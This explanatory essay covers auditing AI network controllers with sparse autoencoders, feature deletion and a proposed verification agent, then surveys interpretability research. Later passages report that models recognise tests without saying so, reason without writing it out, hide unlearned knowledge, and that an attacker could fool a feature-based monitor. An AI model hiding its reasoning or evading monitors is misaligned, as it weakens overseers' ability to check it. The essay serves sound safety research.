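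However, the approach works best where a neural network is least necessary, as Aravantinos and Diehl's argument about low-level requirements would suggest. The A3 detector is ordinary code, so that part of the task does not need a neural network. An AI function would be useful mainly for decisions the standard leaves open, such as choosing between two suitable neighbours, and the detector cannot check those decisions.

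### Finding the features

Jiang and colleagues have carried out two of the audit's three steps. They used a model built on Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model. Their data was recorded signalling from LTE, the 4G standard, although the paper's title refers to 6G.

The auditor first looks for the parts of the model that carry each concept. These may not be single neurons. According to *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026), a language model encodes more features than it has dimensions, so each feature is a pattern across many neurons, and activating one feature slightly activates others. Researchers call this superposition.

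A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to separate these patterns. It converts a layer's activations, x, into a much longer list of feature activations, f, and then rebuilds x from them:

f = max(0, Wx + b)

x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ + c

Each d is the direction that belongs to one feature. In a common version, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ).

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations, and the second penalises feature activity so that only a few features are active at a time. Training doesn't specify which concepts the features should represent, so people have to work out afterwards what each one represents.

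Jiang and colleagues do this with the detectors. A feature counts as aligned with a concept if its activations match the detector's outputs across many scenarios. They require "a stringent statistical test" of the match but do not name the test. The choice of test matters because there are so many comparisons. Their library has 15 concepts, so an autoencoder with 10,000 features would have 150,000 possible matches. A test that wrongly accepts 1% of unrelated pairs would produce about 1,500 false matches.

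Neuroscientists once put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found apparent brain activity related to the people's emotions because it did not correct for the number of comparisons. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that sparse autoencoders and several other methods can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. An auditor should therefore run the same search on an untrained copy of the model and count the "concepts" it finds.

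### Why a matching feature may be unused

Even a genuine match does not show that the model uses the concept. Probes, which are small classifiers that predict a concept from a network's activations, have the same problem because they can detect information that the rest of the network does not use. This includes the probes used to compute concept activation vectors.

The A3 condition is a clear example because checking it only involves adding and comparing numbers. If a layer carries the measurements forward, a probe can do this arithmetic itself and detect A3 perfectly. Instead of using A3, the network might hand over every phone that approaches a particular motorway bridge, because most handovers in its training data happened there. It would do well in tests on the same area and fail when the operator moved the antennas.

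*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists among the field's unsolved problems that probes detect correlations rather than the variables that cause the network's behaviour. Finding those variables requires intervening on the network. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes the two main kinds of intervention, deleting a piece of the model and replacing it.

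### Switching features off

In the second step, Jiang and colleagues delete the aligned features. For a single direction d of length 1, the calculation is

x′ = x − (x · d)d.

If the activations are (2, 0, 1) and the direction is (0.6, 0, 0.8), the reading is 1.2 + 0.8 = 2. Subtracting twice the direction leaves activations of (0.8, 0, −0.6), and the new reading is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. The rest of the network then runs on the altered activations.

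Deleting any features may damage a model, so the researchers also deleted the same number of random features as a comparison. They then deleted only the features for one concept and compared 200 tasks that involve it with 200 that do not. The standard determines which tasks involve a handover, so the grouping does not depend on the model. The table gives the results for the model's last layer and the handover concept.

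| Features removed | Tasks | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All aligned features | All test tasks | Falls from 59.2% to 4.2% |
| Same number of random features | All test tasks | Falls from 59.2% to 46.8% |
| 58 handover features | Handover tasks | Falls from 96% to 0% |
| 58 handover features | Other tasks | Falls by 8.5 points |
| 58 random features | Either group | Changes by less than 2 points |

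Jiang and colleagues divide the loss on the tasks that involve a concept by the loss on the other tasks, and call the result the concept's selectivity. For handovers it is 96 / 8.5, or about 11. Three other concepts, including A3, had selectivities between about 5 and 13. On a second model, Gemma-2-2B, the selectivity for handovers was about 10.

This is much better evidence of use than a probe could give. The model's correct handover decisions clearly depend on those 58 features. The result for A3, at the low end of the range, is less clear-cut, because deleting its features lowered scores by 100 points on the A3 tasks and by about 20 on unrelated tasks. This may be partly because feature directions overlap, so removing everything along one direction also removes part of its neighbours.

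The results also do not show that the model applies the rule. By the last layer, the model has done nearly all its computing, so a "handover" feature there may represent the answer the model is about to give. Deleting it would then reduce accuracy to zero even if the model had reached that answer by recognising the motorway bridge. At the first layer, deleting all the aligned features did only about 2.4 times as much damage as deleting random ones, compared with about 4.4 times at the last layer.

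An auditor could test this directly, because A3 has an exact threshold. In the earlier example, raising the neighbour's signal from −96.5 to −95.5 dBm makes the condition true. If the model applies the rule, this small increase should change its A3 features and any decision that depends on A3, but if it relies on the location, neither should change.

### When other components compensate

Deletion can also make a concept look unused when the network relies on it. Suppose two features both carry A3, each with an activation of 1 when the condition holds, and the network allows a handover if their sum is at least 1. If the auditor deletes either feature alone, the sum is still 1 and the decision doesn't change, so each feature appears not to matter. But deleting both stops every handover.

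The melanoma classifier may have had this kind of problem, since it still responded strongly to red after the researchers pruned the neurons they had labelled as spurious. Compensation is most dangerous with spurious concepts, because the operator may put a controller into service if an auditor wrongly concludes that it ignores the motorway bridge. If the auditor wrongly concludes that it ignores A3, engineers will only lose some time investigating.

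Deleting all the features for a concept together, as Jiang and colleagues did, reduces this risk, but only if the first step found them all. Another check is to switch off everything except the chosen features. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) uses this check to confirm that a set of features reproduces the behaviour of the whole model. A set that passes is enough to produce the decision, although the model could still have a backup elsewhere.

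Deletion can also mislead in the opposite direction, by putting the network into a state that no real input would produce. This probably caused the 12.4-point loss with random features. The same paper argues that setting a neuron to zero is hard to justify, but that setting a sparse feature to zero is reasonable because features are inactive on most inputs.

Replacing a concept's features is often more informative than deleting them. The auditor could run the model on a scenario where A3 fails, insert the A3 features from one where it holds, and see whether the model now chooses a handover. If the change merely damaged the model, it might give any wrong answer, but if the model uses the concept, it should give the specific answer that matches the inserted features.

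### Checking decisions in a live network

The third step is still a proposal. The first two steps produce a baseline, a record of which features represent each concept and how much the decisions depend on them. A separate program, the "verification agent", would then compare each live decision with the baseline. If the model ordered a handover while its handover features were inactive, the agent would flag the decision as a shortcut, even if it happened to be correct.

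The agent could raise an alarm or block the decision, in which case the network would fall back on the ordinary 3GPP logic. This is an advantage over the pedestrian detector, which has no conventional program to take over. These decisions must be made within tens to hundreds of milliseconds. Jiang and colleagues expect the check to fit within that time, but nobody has measured how long it takes on a real network.

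They also have not measured how many alarms would point to real faults. If a controller made a million decisions a day, the agent flagged 1% of them, and 2% of the flagged decisions were wrong, engineers would receive 10,000 alarms for 200 faults. An attacker who knew the baseline could keep the right features active while steering the decision some other way. Retraining may also invalidate the baseline, and the usual measures of similarity between two model versions can stay high even if the few features that matter have changed.

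To test the verification agent, Jiang and colleagues suggest building some controllers that rely on a planted shortcut and others that use the protocol's concepts, then counting how often the agent tells them apart. Rahman and colleagues tested their melanoma audit in a similar way. A regulator should probably ask for this result before accepting any certificate from the agent. In the report format that Jiang and colleagues propose, the regulator would also see the library version, the baseline, the results of both deletion tests, and the tolerance that triggers an alarm.

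### Language models without a protocol

The Qwen language model's task in this study came with a rulebook, but most uses of language models don't have one. For example, a developer might require that an assistant behave the same way whether or not it recognises that it is being tested. No program can calculate from a conversation whether the model has recognised the test, so the auditor has nothing exact to compare a feature with.

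Sharkey and colleagues describe two ways to study a network, which correspond to the two directions of a trace. Researchers can start from a concept and look for the components that represent it, or start from the components and work out what each one does. Starting from the components is necessary because networks often do not solve problems as people do. One small network, trained to add numbers on a cycle like the hours on a clock, learned to do so with a Fourier transform, which breaks a pattern into waves. An auditor who searched it for textbook concepts such as "carry the one" would have found nothing, although its answers were right.

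Sparse autoencoders seemed to offer a way to start from the components, since they produce a list of features without needing a list of concepts. For a backward trace, that list would have to cover nearly everything the model does. In a forum comment, Bushnaq (2024, *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*) estimated that replacing a layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction typically made the model only as good as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Newer autoencoders may lose less, but whatever the reconstruction leaves out has no feature to trace to a requirement.

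Other sets of features may also be just as reasonable. The training objective rewards accurate reconstruction with few active features, and two different sets could meet it about equally well. One autoencoder might have a single feature for handovers, while another has a separate feature for each cause of handover. Méloux and colleagues argue that this lack of a unique answer helps explain why findings in the field vary so much and generalise poorly. An applicant who relied on sparse features would need to train several autoencoders and show that the audit reached the same conclusion with each.

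Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that public benchmarks score autoencoders but do not yet establish that the features capture the model's own computation.

### How useful the features are

Sparse features have still proved useful for investigating particular incidents. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) calls them a valuable tool for studying safety-related behaviour. The company's researchers typically start with a conversation in which the model did something worrying and look for the features that were active. They say this is difficult in practice because even a short conversation can produce thousands or millions of feature activations, and many features are "boring" ones that track things like grammar.

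One remedy is to average the activations over a whole message before training the autoencoder. If a message has 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and 50 features are active on each, an auditor has 50,000 activations to read. Averaging reduces this to about 50. In one example, a model said that 95 was the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The ordinary features mostly concerned digits and arithmetic, while the strongest averaged feature represented wrong answers to number puzzles.

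Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared the two methods and chose the averaged features as the better description of the message 77% of the time. But when it had to pick the right message out of ten, it succeeded 74% of the time with averaged features and 95% with ordinary ones, so averaging loses detail. This evaluation also relies on a model's judgment, whereas anyone can check the A3 detector's answers with a calculator.

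Some researchers now doubt that sparse autoencoders are necessary. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata argues that the field misread its early evidence for superposition and that most single neurons are understandable. From preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main function (counting positive and negative activations separately) and that only 2% to 4% are not yet understood. A 2023 project he started at OpenAI had found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable.

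If this is right, auditors could study the network itself instead of an approximation. But Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis, and others are unconvinced. According to *Media Monitor*'s (2026) summary of a report in *MIT Technology Review*, Chris Potts of Stanford University called the idea little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. The two figures are not directly comparable, because an engineer could know what every neuron responds to and still not know how billions of connections turn those responses into a decision.

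In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that neurons chosen without labelled examples detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than trained classifiers. The neurons steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did, which is evidence that the neurons affect its output. Shone and Dunlap also examined models trained to "unlearn" hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the unlearning methods seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and a test of the model's answers could easily miss this.

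### The move away from full explanation

The largest research groups no longer treat a complete account of a network as their main goal. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced a move from ambitious reverse engineering to solving specific safety problems and measuring the results (Smith, Nanda and colleagues, 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*).

Anthropic's team made a similar announcement a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that the team used to focus mainly on a long-term effort to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components. It now prioritises work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as finding the causes of unwanted behaviour and detecting reasoning that a model does not write down.

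One of the more promising tools translates activations into ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. The reward is higher when the rebuilt activation is closer to the original. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model had recognised a test but not mentioned it.

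This tool can find concepts that nobody thought to list, so it could help with the backward trace. But its training rewards descriptions for allowing an accurate reconstruction, not directly for being true. A misleading description would do just as well if the second model had learned to decode it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings with other methods, and an auditor would have to do the same. Like probe results, the descriptions also show what information an activation contains but do not prove that the model uses it.

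Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools like these, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary defence. The alternative, reading a model's answers and written reasoning, may be becoming less effective. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which leaves less of that reasoning in the text for a monitor to check.
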